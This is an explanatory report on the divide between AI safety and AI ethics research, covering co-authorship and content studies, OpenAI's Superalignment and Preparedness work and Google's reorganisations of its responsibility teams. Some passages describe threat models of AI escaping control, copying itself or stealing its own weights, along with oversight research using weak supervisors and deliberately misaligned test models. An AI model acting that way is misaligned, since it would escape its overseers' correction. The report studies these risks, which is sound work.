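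Suppose a hiring model screens 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 40 in the first group and 20 in the second meet the job's written requirements. If the model passes exactly those who qualify, it accepts the first group at twice the rate of the second. If it passes equal numbers from each group, it must reject some qualified people or accept some unqualified ones. An engineer can build either version, but someone first has to decide which is fair.

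The best reply is that ethics researchers have produced many practical tools. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) lists model cards, methods for detecting bias, and datasheets, which record what a dataset contains and where it came from. Some ethics proposals aren't meant for engineers. For example, giving a rejected applicant someone to appeal to requires staff and a procedure, whatever the model does. Safety researchers have the same difficulty with their own goals, since there is no agreed way to specify "human values".

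This complaint may also matter less to safety researchers than how the ethics side treats catastrophic risk. Bristow and colleagues do not list it among the safety side's grievances. They report that safety researchers accuse the ethics side of dismissing catastrophic risk without sound arguments and of mocking language models as "spicy autocorrect". Working only on present harms can seem futile to someone who expects AI to escape human control.

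Much of the quarrel rests on a factual disagreement about how likely people are to lose control of AI. People who think this is a serious possibility within decades see research on extinction risk as urgent, while those who think it nearly impossible see the research as a waste. The two sides also tend to have different values. Bristow and colleagues find that safety researchers mostly try to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics researchers give priority to people who are already disadvantaged. But they warn against dividing everyone into two camps, because many people hold views from both or from neither. By September 2026, *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) was describing a range of competing voices rather than two opposing sides.

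### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the divide by looking at who writes papers together. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They searched the papers for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove irrelevant results. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

A paper that matched only safety keywords counted as pure safety, one that matched only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and the rest as mixed. Only 9.5% of papers were mixed. The researchers labeled authors the same way, based on all their papers. The author network included only the 4,564 people with at least two papers.

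Homophily is the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. Here it means the share of co-author links that join two people in the same field. If *SS* is the number of links between two safety authors, *EE* the number between two ethics authors, and *SE* the number between one of each, then:

*H* = (*SS* + *EE*) / (*SS* + *EE* + *SE*)

Roytburg and Miller report that more than four in five collaborations stay within one field (83.1% homophily). If authors had chosen partners regardless of field, roughly half would have done so.

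However, 51% of the authors in this network were mixed. Roytburg and Miller don't explain how they treated links to these people, but their other figures suggest that they left those links out. They report that 73.5% of safety authors' links were to other safety authors and 68.2% of ethics authors' links were to other ethics authors. For every 100 links between the fields, those percentages imply about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 of 591 links, or 83.1%, were within one field. The result therefore probably shows that specialists in one field seldom write with specialists in the other. It doesn't show that four-fifths of all collaborations stay within one field.

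The labels are also rough. "Transparency" is an ethics keyword and "AI transparency" is a safety keyword, so one phrase could be enough to label a paper as mixed. The study left out preprints, which researchers post online before or instead of formal review. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that safety researchers often publish new work as preprints and blog posts, so the study probably missed much of it.

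According to the paper's summary, 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields. The detailed results, however, are for authors, not papers. Safety authors can be linked to ethics authors through chains in which each person has written a paper with the next. The 5% of authors with the most co-authors appeared on 88.1% of the shortest such chains.

Prolific authors connect distant people in almost any research network, so this concentration doesn't by itself show a fragile link between two separate communities. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the share was still 86.4%. The split between the fields therefore explains little of the concentration.

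Another result makes the gap look smaller. Chains of up to five co-authorship steps connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random. But they connected only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors, so by this measure ethics authors were slightly farther from one another than from safety authors.

### How often papers discuss the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined what 3,555 papers contain rather than who wrote them. Their study was first released in March 2026 and has since been revised. The 1,775 ethics papers come from the field's two main conferences. The 1,780 safety papers include preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

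They gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. The engagement score measures how directly a paper discusses the other field's positions, and the integration score measures how far it combines the two fields' ideas. Scores of 3 and 4 count as high, which produces four modes:

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Typical paper | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | Stays within its own field | 3,373 (95.4%) |
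| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | Includes both fields' concerns but doesn't examine their disagreements | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | Examines the disagreements and looks for joint solutions | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | Rejects the other field's approach | 32 |

The total excludes 19 papers whose full text was unavailable. Of the 32 confrontational papers, 26 came from ethics and six from safety. One of the ethics papers argued that people who fear losing control of AI assume it works better than it often does.

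The language model GPT-6 Luna read the papers and assigned the scores. The researchers then scored 272 papers themselves, including 100 that the model had called disengaged. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was initially 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Where the researchers disagreed with the model, they read its reasons and changed their own scores when persuaded. This raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62, but their final scores were no longer an independent check on the model's.

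The counts in the three small groups are therefore uncertain. If the model was wrong about only 1% of the papers it labelled disengaged, about 34 papers would belong in other groups, more than the whole confrontational group. The finding that the great majority of papers are disengaged is more reliable, because it would hold even with several times as many errors.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a "deliberate refusal" to discuss the tensions between the fields, but their scores don't show whether an omission was deliberate. A paper that never mentions the other field gets the lowest engagement score whatever the reason, as 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers did. Someone studying how a robot explores a room safely may have no reason to mention hiring discrimination. Confrontational papers, which are better evidence of hostility than silence, made up less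 than 1% of the total.

A lack of discussion between the fields can still cause harm when one field's solution affects the other's problem. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite research in which methods for reducing toxic language made models more biased against marginalised groups. A safety team that tested only for toxicity would have considered those methods a success. The two fields overlap most directly on the question of whose values an AI system should follow. None of the 91 papers in the bridging and confrontational groups addressed making models robust against attack.

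### What publications can't show about company teams

Neither study compared teams within companies. Teams that review the same launch every week may never write a paper together, and co-authors may work for different employers and never discuss a product. Many people who work in security or in trust and safety publish little, and companies usually keep launch reviews and incident reports internal. Companies can also influence what researchers publish, as Google tried to do with *Stochastic Parrots*.

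The studies therefore can't show whether a shared manager makes ethics and alignment staff cooperate, or whether one team takes money from the other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave questions about institutions and incentives to researchers who do fieldwork. Answering them for companies would require comparing budgets and launch decisions before and after a reorganization, and interviewing staff from both teams.

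## OpenAI divides its safety work, 2022–2024

OpenAI is one of the few companies for which some of this evidence is public. It has published its procedure for release decisions, journalists have reported on one team's computing budget, and former executives and staff have testified in court. In 2022 the company made a method from alignment research part of its main product. By the end of 2023 it had divided most of its safety work among three groups, each concerned with a different generation of models, and within a year it had dissolved one of them.

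### From alignment research to ChatGPT

The method that taught a simulated robot to do a backflip also works on language models. OpenAI applied it in three steps:

1. **Examples.** People write good answers to a range of requests, and the model learns to imitate them.
2. **Comparisons.** The model writes several answers to one request and people rank them. A second model, called the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the answers people preferred.
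3. **Practice.** The first model writes new answers, and training pushes it toward those that the reward model scores highly. A penalty stops it from drifting too far from where it started.

If the reward model gives two answers the scores *a* and *b*, its estimate of the chance that a person would prefer the first is:

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*b* − *a*))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of two points means about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these estimates fit the choices people made.

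OpenAI used this method on GPT-3 in early 2022, and in much the same form on ChatGPT, which it released that November. Human feedback was one of three lines of work on Jan Leike's alignment team, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The other two were training AI to help people evaluate AI and training AI to do alignment research.

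The method doesn't determine which answers people should prefer. Suppose a user asks ChatGPT for an email that appears to come from a bank. The user may be a fraudster, or may run a company's security training and want a realistic example. A policy writer has to decide whether to allow the request, and the people ranking answers need to apply the same rule. Otherwise the model learns to refuse requests the rules permit or help with ones they forbid.

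Even a well-trained model sometimes complies with harmful requests, so the company also needs staff who look for abuse and close accounts. If they notice that fraudsters now ask for a scam email as a scene in a novel, the people training the model need examples of that trick. OpenAI's own model wrote the harmful text, and the company could retrain it. This gave trust and safety staff a reason to work with alignment researchers. Their counterparts at Facebook or Twitter, who removed posts written by users, had never had that reason.

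OpenAI (2025) described this exchange as routine. Its platform safety teams write the usage policies, watch how people use the models, act against abusers and pass what they learn to the "upstream safety teams".

### Dave Willner's trust and safety team

OpenAI's first head of trust and safety, Dave Willner, came from social media. He started at Facebook in 2008 helping users reset their passwords, then joined its original team of moderators and wrote its first systematic content policies, according to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Dave Willner*. He later built Airbnb's community policy team. He left Airbnb in 2021 and consulted for OpenAI before taking the permanent job.

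Willner announced in July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT's release, that he was stepping down. TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Head of Trust and Safety Steps Down for Advisory Role* quotes his explanation that he had young children and a very intense job. He decided to leave the role after attending TrustCon. The US Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI at the time, but his published reasons do not suggest a dispute over policy.

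Reuters' *OpenAI's head of trust and safety steps down* (2023) reported that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, temporarily took over direct management of the team and that Willner agreed to advise until the end of the year. OpenAI told The Verge that it wanted a "technically-skilled lead" to design and build systems for safe use and growth. Willner had built his career on writing and applying rules, so the company seems to have wanted a different kind of manager.

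### Three groups for three generations of models

Two weeks before Willner left, OpenAI announced a new alignment team called Superalignment. In October 2023 it added Preparedness, which would test its most advanced models for catastrophic risks. A third group, Safety Systems, dealt with models already in use. The Decoder reproduced an OpenAI diagram showing the three side by side.

| | Safety Systems | Preparedness | Superalignment |
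|---|---|---|---|
| **Models** | Those in use, such as ChatGPT | The most advanced models in development | Future models much smarter than people |
| **Threat model** | Abuse, bias and unreliable behaviour in current products | A model helps someone cause a catastrophe, or begins to act and copy itself independently | A model stops following human intent and people can't correct it |
| **Time horizon** | The present | From the next model to AGI | Possibly within the decade; solution due in four years |
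| **Leader** | Lilian Weng | Aleksander Mądry | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike |
| **Powers** | Built safeguards for released models | Scored risks and recommended action; could not stop a release itself | Chose its own research, with a promised share of computing power; advised on risk scores |

Safety Systems handled the widest range of everyday problems. An OpenAI job advertisement, *Software Engineer, AI Safety*, traced the team's work to the company's years of "practical alignment work and applied safety efforts". OODA Loop gave racist bias in AI as an example of the problems the team handled. At Google or Microsoft, a responsible AI team would have handled that subject.

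Preparedness had a narrower subject. OpenAI asked it to find out how dangerous its models would be in the wrong hands, how to monitor and protect against those dangers, and what thieves could do with stolen model weights. Mądry, a professor at MIT, planned to hire national security experts as well as computer scientists. The team offered $25,000 in credits for each of the ten best ideas from the public about overlooked dangers. It received hundreds of entries, and about 70% of entrants emphasised that the models could help malicious people persuade others.

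OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) starts from a weakness in training from human feedback, the method behind ChatGPT. The method works only if people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Most people can do this for something as simple as a backflip, but very few could find a flaw that a superhuman programmer had hidden in a million lines of code.

The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one and run it at very large scale. To be able to trust it, the researchers would first use AI to help people evaluate other AI. They would also automate the search for bad behaviour and for suspicious activity inside a model. Finally, they would deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether their methods detected the misalignment. OpenAI set the team a goal of solving the core technical problems in four years, which included convincing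 other researchers that they were solved. OpenAI left misuse, bias, disinformation and overreliance to other groups.

Dividing the work by model generation made one group responsible for each stage and put people from different professions together. But the three groups had unequal claims on the company's resources. Safety Systems helped OpenAI sell its products, and Preparedness had to test each major model before release. No launch depended on Superalignment, so its budget relied on a promise and its leaders' standing.

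### How the first Preparedness Framework worked

On 18 December 2023 the company published OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), its first frontier safety policy. It covered risks that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or kill or severely harm many people. Preparedness would score each model in four categories: cybersecurity, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), persuasion, and model autonomy. The scores ran from low to critical, as these two categories illustrate:

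| Score | Weapons | Model autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| **Low** | About as useful as a textbook or search engine | Takes single actions when told to |
| **Medium** | Gives experts meaningfully better help with a known threat | Reliably completes varied chains of actions and acquires resources |
| **High** | Enables people with basic training to create a known threat, or an expert to develop a new one | Does open-ended research work that brings self-improvement significantly closer |
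| **Critical** | Enables anyone to create a known threat, enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or does the whole job through connected equipment | Survives and copies itself in the outside world, steals its own weights, or does AI research unaided |

The team scored each category twice. It first tested the model without safeguards, including versions specially trained for the misuse in question, to approximate the worst case, and then repeated the tests with safeguards in place. OpenAI planned to run the tests throughout training, including whenever the effective computing power used to train a model more than doubled.

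OpenAI set three rules based on the scores. It could release a model only if every category scored medium or below with safeguards. It could continue developing a model only if every category scored high or below with safeguards. Otherwise, it could only work on making the model safer. If any category reached high without safeguards, the security team had to strengthen protection against theft.

If a model scored high for weapons and low in the other three categories, OpenAI could not release it as it was, because the rules used the worst score rather than the average. OpenAI could release it if refusal training and restricted access brought the weapons score down to medium. The company would still have to guard the weights more closely, because a thief could run the model without those safeguards.

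If a model reached the critical level without safeguards, OpenAI also required dependable evidence that it would not start critically dangerous tasks unless explicitly told to. Producing that evidence is an alignment research problem, and nobody had a reliable way to do it for models more capable than their testers.

OpenAI also called the thresholds speculative, and its sample scorecard used placeholders such as "X%" where results would go. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, still liked that the company had set separate limits for release and further training.

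#### Who could stop a release

The Preparedness team sent a monthly report to the company's leaders, its board and a new Safety Advisory Group, with members from across the company. The group judged the evidence, and its chair sent a recommendation to the chief executive, Sam Altman, or his designee, who made the decision. The board received the documents automatically and could reverse the decision.

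Neither Preparedness nor the advisory group could hold a model back on its own. OpenAI's leaders appointed the group's members after consulting the board, and they could make decisions without the group, which had no power to "filibuster" under the framework. Anyone at OpenAI who wanted to hold a model back had to persuade the chief executive or, failing that, the board. Microsoft's security advisers, by contrast, could block a product unless senior executives overruled them.

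The board had the formal power to reverse Altman's release decisions, but recent events had made that power harder to use. In November 2023 the directors fired Altman, and he returned within days after the staff rebelled. Sutskever and several other directors who had voted to remove him then left the board. *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol* describes the framework as part of a retrenchment after that episode. Reversing a release decision would have been a much smaller step than dismissing Altman, but any director considering it knew that several of those who had last opposed him were no longer on the board.

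### The promise to Superalignment

OpenAI had promised Superalignment "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years". Compute means the specialised chips that train and run AI models, or time on them. Leike wrote at the time that this was not a small amount. OpenAI repeated the figure to the UK's AI Safety Summit that autumn, specifying that it applied to compute secured by June 2023.

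The promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by June 2023. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, it owed the team 20, which would be 5% of the total if OpenAI later had 400. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) also cites a person familiar with the team who said nobody had explained whether the promise meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the remainder at the end.

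OpenAI fell far short under any of the more generous readings. Kahn's half-dozen sources agreed that the team never received close to 20% of the capacity the company had secured by July 2023. The team got a much smaller allocation in the ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra capacity between budgets, but the sources said senior managers routinely refused Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Murati and others took part in the decisions.

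The team did publish some research. In December 2023 it reported experiments in which a weak model supervised a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a superhuman system. The researchers trained a small model on a task, had it label new examples, mistakes included, and then trained a much larger model on those labels. They measured how much of the gap between the two models the larger one recovered:

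Gap recovered = (*student* − *weak*) / (*strong* − *weak*)

Here *weak* is the small model's score, *student* is the large model's score after learning from the small model, and *strong* is the large model's score when trained with correct labels. With scores of 60%, 72% and 80%, for example, the student recovers 12 of 20 points, or 60% of the gap. On many language tasks, the large model outperformed the small one. It recovered far less of the gap when predicting which chatbot answer people would prefer, as the reward model does in ChatGPT's training.

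According to one of Kahn's sources, the shortage of computing power held back the team's more ambitious ideas. Five sources said the shortage got worse after the attempt to remove Altman. Sutskever never returned to work after that, so the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. A sixth source said the team had lacked computing power from the beginning. If so, Sutskever's fall from favour can't be the main cause of the team's trouble.

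All of these people spoke anonymously and may have had grievances, but they agreed on the central fact, and Leike soon supported much of their account under his own name. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

### The resignations and OpenAI's reply

Sutskever announced on 14 May 2024 that he was leaving OpenAI. He praised the company's leaders and said he was confident they would build AGI safely. Leike resigned the same week and criticized the company in posts reported in CBS News' *OpenAI leader Jan Leike resigns*. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months, sometimes struggling to get enough computing power for crucial research.

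OpenAI then told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the group and reassigning them within the company. The Verge reported that John Schulman, another co-founder, took over Leike's responsibilities. The change mostly dispersed the team, although alignment work kept a senior leader until August, when Schulman left for Anthropic, which Leike had already joined.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike jointly. They thanked him and wrote that safety work had to keep up with each new model. They said this required "a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing, careful consideration at every step", along with strong security and harmony between safety and capabilities. Their reply emphasized testing models in development and did not explain what had happened with the computing power.

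That emphasis is defensible, because researchers can test a method on a model that exists, and nobody yet knew which theories about superintelligence would matter. But OpenAI had created Superalignment because it believed that techniques for current models would fail on much more capable ones. Better testing of current models does not solve that problem, and the company had said less than a year earlier that superintelligence might arrive within the decade.

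Few other departing staff gave detailed accounts, but Daniel Kokotajlo told Vox that he had gradually lost trust in OpenAI's leaders to handle AGI responsibly. Others had reason to keep quiet, because OpenAI's exit agreements let it take back former employees' vested shares if they criticised it, and those who refused to sign could also lose their shares. Altman said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing the paperwork. Public criticism from this period may therefore understate how many people were unhappy.

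At the AI Seoul Summit, within days of the resignations, OpenAI published a list of ten safety practices it used. It also joined other companies in promising to publish frontier safety policies, though it had already published its own.

Two months later, in July 2024, OpenAI moved Mądry, the first leader of Preparedness, to work on AI reasoning. Rafieyan, in *Lilian Weng, vice president of research and safety at OpenAI*, wrote that Weng took over the team, while The Information named Joaquin Quiñonero Candela as its new head. Both could be right if Candela ran the team and Weng oversaw it. Johannes Heidecke succeeded Weng at Safety Systems the same year, so by the end of 2024 all three groups had lost the people who led them in 2023. Preparedness itself survived, though Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, reported that by 2026 even its survival was in dispute.

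### The Safety and Security Committee

Later in May 2024 OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee and gave it 90 days to review the company's safeguards. Altman, the chief executive, was one of its first members, so he was helping to supervise his own decisions. In September the board turned it into an oversight committee that did not include him. Zico Kolter, the director of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The Decoder listed the other members as Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

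According to Peters, the company's leaders now had to brief this committee on safety evaluations before major releases, and the committee could delay a launch until its concerns were addressed. For the first time, major releases had to pass a check outside management. The full board could already reverse a decision under the first Preparedness Framework, but a small committee with its own chair and a duty to examine each major release was more likely to do so. But the committee's members still sat on OpenAI's board and relied largely on information from the staff whose work they were checking.

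Kolter interpreted the job broadly. "Very much we're not just talking about existential concerns here," he said in an interview carried by Fortune (2025). The interview mentioned harm to users' mental health as well as weapons of mass destruction. By then, California and Delaware had made the committee's oversight a condition of letting OpenAI restructure its business.

In May 2026 Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally delayed model releases, Lopatto and Field reported. His testimony is the best evidence that the committee has used its power, but it doesn't by itself show how much the committee changed, because a delay can mean a few days for an extra test or months for a new safeguard.

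In the same case, Murati testified about another internal safety board, which reviewed new models before release but could examine only those that executives sent it. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, she said Altman had once told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip this review. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered no.

### The end of AGI Readiness

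Unlike the three main groups, Miles Brundage's AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on whether the company, governments and the public were prepared for highly capable AI. Its members studied policy and economics as well as technical questions, and had no part in approving individual models.

Brundage resigned in October 2024. In his farewell essay he wrote that he wanted to publish more freely and be more independent of the industry. He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI, and that the world wasn't either. He presented this as a view many of OpenAI's leaders would share, not as an accusation against them. OpenAI moved his team's economic researchers under its new chief economist and spread the others among several teams.

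Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AGI Readiness, gave a more critical account at the Musk trial. She had found OpenAI very research-focused when she joined in 2021. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that she and a former board member testified that the push to sell products had compromised the company's commitment to safety. Musk owned a competing AI company and had an interest in such testimony, but Campbell's description of the change resembles what Leike had written two years earlier.

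Kolter told the court that other teams were doing some of the research that Superalignment and AGI Readiness had begun. By then, about 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI, including a separate alignment team. That is far more than the roughly 25 people the company reassigned in May 2024, but the total includes people who write rules for models, build guardrails and investigate abuse. OpenAI has not published how much computing power its alignment researchers received after Superalignment closed, so outsiders can't compare it with the amount originally promised.

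## Google moves its responsibility teams, 2018–2026

Google more often kept its responsibility staff and changed who managed them, whereas OpenAI created and dissolved several safety groups within a few years. Between 2018 and 2026, Google's global affairs division, research division, central trust and safety team and Google DeepMind each managed parts of this work at different times. In September 2026, Google moved about 90 people from Google DeepMind to global affairs, two years after it had moved other responsibility staff into Google DeepMind to be near its models.

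### Reviews against the AI Principles

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. Google decided not to renew the contract. That June it published its AI Principles, which listed aims, such as avoiding unfair bias, and uses it would not pursue, such as weapons. Jen Gennai founded the Responsible Innovation team the same year to check projects against the principles, according to HyScaler's *Discover Google AI Ethics Team Crumbles As Leader Departs And Faces Restructuring*.

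That December, Kent Walker, who ran global affairs, described the review process. Gennai's team, which included social scientists, ethicists, human rights specialists and lawyers, made the first assessment. It considered a project's best and worst possible outcomes, and how severe and likely they were. Senior specialists from across the company then advised on the technology, and a council of senior executives decided the hardest cases.

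Google carried out more than 100 reviews in the first six months, and most projects passed. Researchers working on lip-reading software had to explain more clearly its limits and its benefits for disabled people. Google held back a few products, including a general-purpose face-recognition service.

Most reviews were voluntary, and Blake Lemoine said this was true even for Search, Ads and YouTube. The team's size is probably part of the reason. According to BTW Media, it had about 30 people and completed more than 500 reviews in 2023, or roughly ten a week. It could not have examined every AI feature at a company with about 180,000 employees. Compulsory reviews would also have let a small team outside the product groups delay their launches, which few product managers would have welcomed.

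Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that members of the team had judged Bard, Google's first public chatbot, unready for launch because it could cause harm, and that Gennai had overruled them. She replied that she had added to their list of risks and sent the analysis to senior leaders, who approved a limited, experimental launch. By both accounts, the reviewers could advise against a launch but not prevent one.

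By then Responsible Innovation belonged to the Office of Compliance and Integrity, part of global affairs. Google had hundreds of other people working on AI oversight, but BTW Media describes this team as the most prominent because its remit covered all the company's core services.

### The merger of Google Brain and DeepMind

Until 2023 Google had two leading AI laboratories. Google Brain was part of Google Research, under Jeff Dean, while DeepMind had kept much of its independence since Google bought it in 2014. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, Sundar Pichai combined them as Google DeepMind under Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind. The merged laboratory built Gemini to compete with OpenAI's models.

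The rest of Google Research went to another executive, James Manyika. Fortune (2023) reported that it would continue to work on responsible AI, privacy, quantum computing, health and climate. It therefore seems to have kept the teams that Google had gathered under Marian Croak in February 2021, partly to stabilise them after Timnit Gebru's exit, as Grant and Bass reported. These included the Ethical AI team, which had begun inside Google Brain. By 2023, the researchers who built Brain's models had moved to a different division from the people who studied the models' harms.

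DeepMind brought its own review body to the merger, the Responsibility and Safety Council, which was co-chaired by its chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, and also checked projects against the AI Principles. By mid-2023, Google had responsibility staff in global affairs, Google Research and Google DeepMind, reporting to three different senior executives. A product manager might not have known which of them to ask, so Google had a practical reason to consolidate the work.

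### Responsible Innovation splits up

In January 2024, Wired reported that Google was breaking up the Responsible Innovation team. Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* describes Gennai's departure as sudden. Sara Tangdall, the team's lead specialist on the ethics of the AI Principles, left the same month for the software company Salesforce. Chen (2024) reports in *Google splits up a key AI ethics watchdog* that about 10% of the staff stayed in the team and 90% moved to trust and safety, or roughly three and 27 people in a team of about 30. BTW Media found no reports of layoffs.

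According to Digital Watch, trust and safety was also part of global affairs, so the reassigned staff remained under the same top executive. But they now worked in a department whose main task was to fight abuse of Google's services.

That department starts with different questions. Suppose a product group wants to sell software that supposedly reads a job applicant's emotions from a video. A trust and safety analyst would write rules and look for customers who broke them. A reviewer applying the AI Principles would first ask whether anyone can reliably infer emotions from a face, and whether Google should sell the product at all. If every customer followed the rules, the analyst might never have reason to ask either question.

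Brian Gabriel, a Google spokesman, said the company was bringing the work into its established trust and safety programmes to strengthen and expand it. He declined to explain how Google would manage future reviews, and BTW Media reported that employees did not know either. The three people who remained would each have had to complete more than 160 reviews a year to match the 2023 total. Either the reassigned staff kept reviewing projects from their new department or Google carried out far fewer reviews, and the company is not known to have disclosed which.

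### Responsible AI teams join Google DeepMind

Three months later, Google moved more of its responsibility staff. In *Building for our AI future*, a memo to employees in April 2024, Pichai wrote that the Responsible AI teams in Google Research would join Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". He added that other responsibility teams had recently moved into the central trust and safety team, where Google was investing more in testing AI. He expected the two changes to make accountability clearer and to help information pass between model builders, product developers and users.

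In the same memo, Pichai moved the last teams in Google Research that built large models into Google DeepMind, along with the responsible AI staff. He listed three subjects that Research would keep, and responsible AI, which had been on the list a year earlier, was not among them. He presented the whole reorganization as a way to build models faster and "improve velocity and execution".

Fox Business' *Google consolidates AI-focused DeepMind, Research teams* noted that two months before the memo, Google had paused Gemini's image generator because it produced historically inaccurate pictures that sometimes replaced white people with people of other races. Google said it had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. It had not tested this bias correction on enough kinds of request. Daily contact between fairness specialists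 and Gemini's developers might have exposed the fault sooner, though Pichai's memo did not connect the transfer with the episode.

Pichai also wrote that Google was standardising its launch requirements for AI features. This probably mattered more than the new reporting lines, because a requirement applies whether or not a product team wants advice. But the memo did not specify who would check that teams met the requirements or who could waive them.

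### DeepMind's alignment researchers

DeepMind's alignment researchers changed managers less often. Their AGI Safety and Alignment Team grew out of two earlier teams, Alignment and Scalable Alignment, according to a Google DeepMind hiring notice. At first, alignment work overlapped with responsible AI work. When DeepMind advertised jobs on the earlier teams, it listed analyses of both existing harms and long-term risks as part of the Scalable Alignment Team's work.

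In August 2024 the Google DeepMind team said it had two parts. One did alignment research, and the other, Frontier Safety, tested models for dangerous capabilities and worked on the company's frontier safety policy. The team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first part of 2024, nearly doubling in under two years. A member said any headcount between 30 and 50 was defensible, depending on who was included. The team was still not much larger than the Responsible Innovation team that Google had just split up.

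It belonged to a wider AI Safety and Alignment organisation under Anca Dragan. Her other groups included Gemini Safety, which trained current models to behave safely, and Voices of All in Alignment, which worked on models for people with differing values and viewpoints. Responsible AI staff elsewhere would have considered the second group's subject part of their own field. Dragan therefore managed work on both present and future problems, inside the laboratory that built the models.

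An AGI Safety Council led by Shane Legg, outside the team's hierarchy, also dealt with the subject, according to Google DeepMind (2025). *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an outside survey, listed seven safety groups at the laboratory. One worked on loss of control and another on practical measures such as banning abusive accounts and training models to refuse requests.

The reporting line stayed fairly stable, but the work changed a good deal. A reader discussing the August 2024 post argued that the alignment team should concentrate on defending current models against real attacks. A team member disagreed, saying that most practical safety work had little to do with misalignment, and guessed that concentrating on it would slow their research about tenfold. By July 2026 the team had moved much closer to the reader's position. Shah and Farquhar give three reasons for working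 on current Gemini models. They think today's models are probably similar enough to the systems that will speed up AI research for the methods to carry over. Choices made now may also shape later models. And if progress is very fast, the next few versions of Gemini may do that research, so they would need to be aligned.

The alignment team thus moved closer to product work without a change of executive. The researchers' own view of the risk was enough to bring about this shift, which a company might otherwise seek through a reorganisation.

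Working near the models did not give alignment researchers influence over how Google sold them. In February 2025 Google removed from its AI Principles the list of uses it would not pursue, including weapons, and in 2026 it signed an AI agreement with the Pentagon. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner writes that he tried to prevent the agreement. He took his case to Dean and other senior people, was told that Google would not give in to the Pentagon, and proposed a framework that he says nobody evaluated. This is only his side of the story, and he resigned over the agreement. Turner relied mainly on private appeals to executives, whereas in 2018 a mass protest over a Pentagon contract had led Google to create a review team.

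### The transfer to global affairs

In August 2026, Pichai and Hassabis announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (2026) that Hassabis would give up daily management of Google DeepMind to become its chair and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief technology officer, took over and reported to Pichai. Kavukcuoglu would oversee Gemini's development, research on the most advanced AI, and the Gemini app. Dean left to start a company. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) linked the changes to Google's struggle to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither Pichai nor Hassabis mentioned the laboratory's safety or responsibility teams in his message to staff.

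Later that month Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal, who had seen an internal email, reported that Google would move its AI responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind and into global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. The move was due in early September, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026).

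Besides working on fairness, the team tested whether Google's models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and studied how chatbots affect their users, including psychologically. Google was therefore moving people who worked on catastrophic risk from misuse as well as people who worked on more ordinary harms.

Some of the staff objected. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which summarises the Journal's report, staff feared that their research would become less independent. They also feared that they would see less of what Gemini's developers were doing and might no longer know which questions to ask. Some asked to move to research groups that were staying in DeepMind, but Google refused. Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team into the unit that runs* (2026) adds that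 staff had taken their objections to managers.

Google denied that the change would affect its safety programmes. It said many teams across the company worked on safety and responsibility, and "bringing our AI responsibility teams closer together" would strengthen their influence on models and products.

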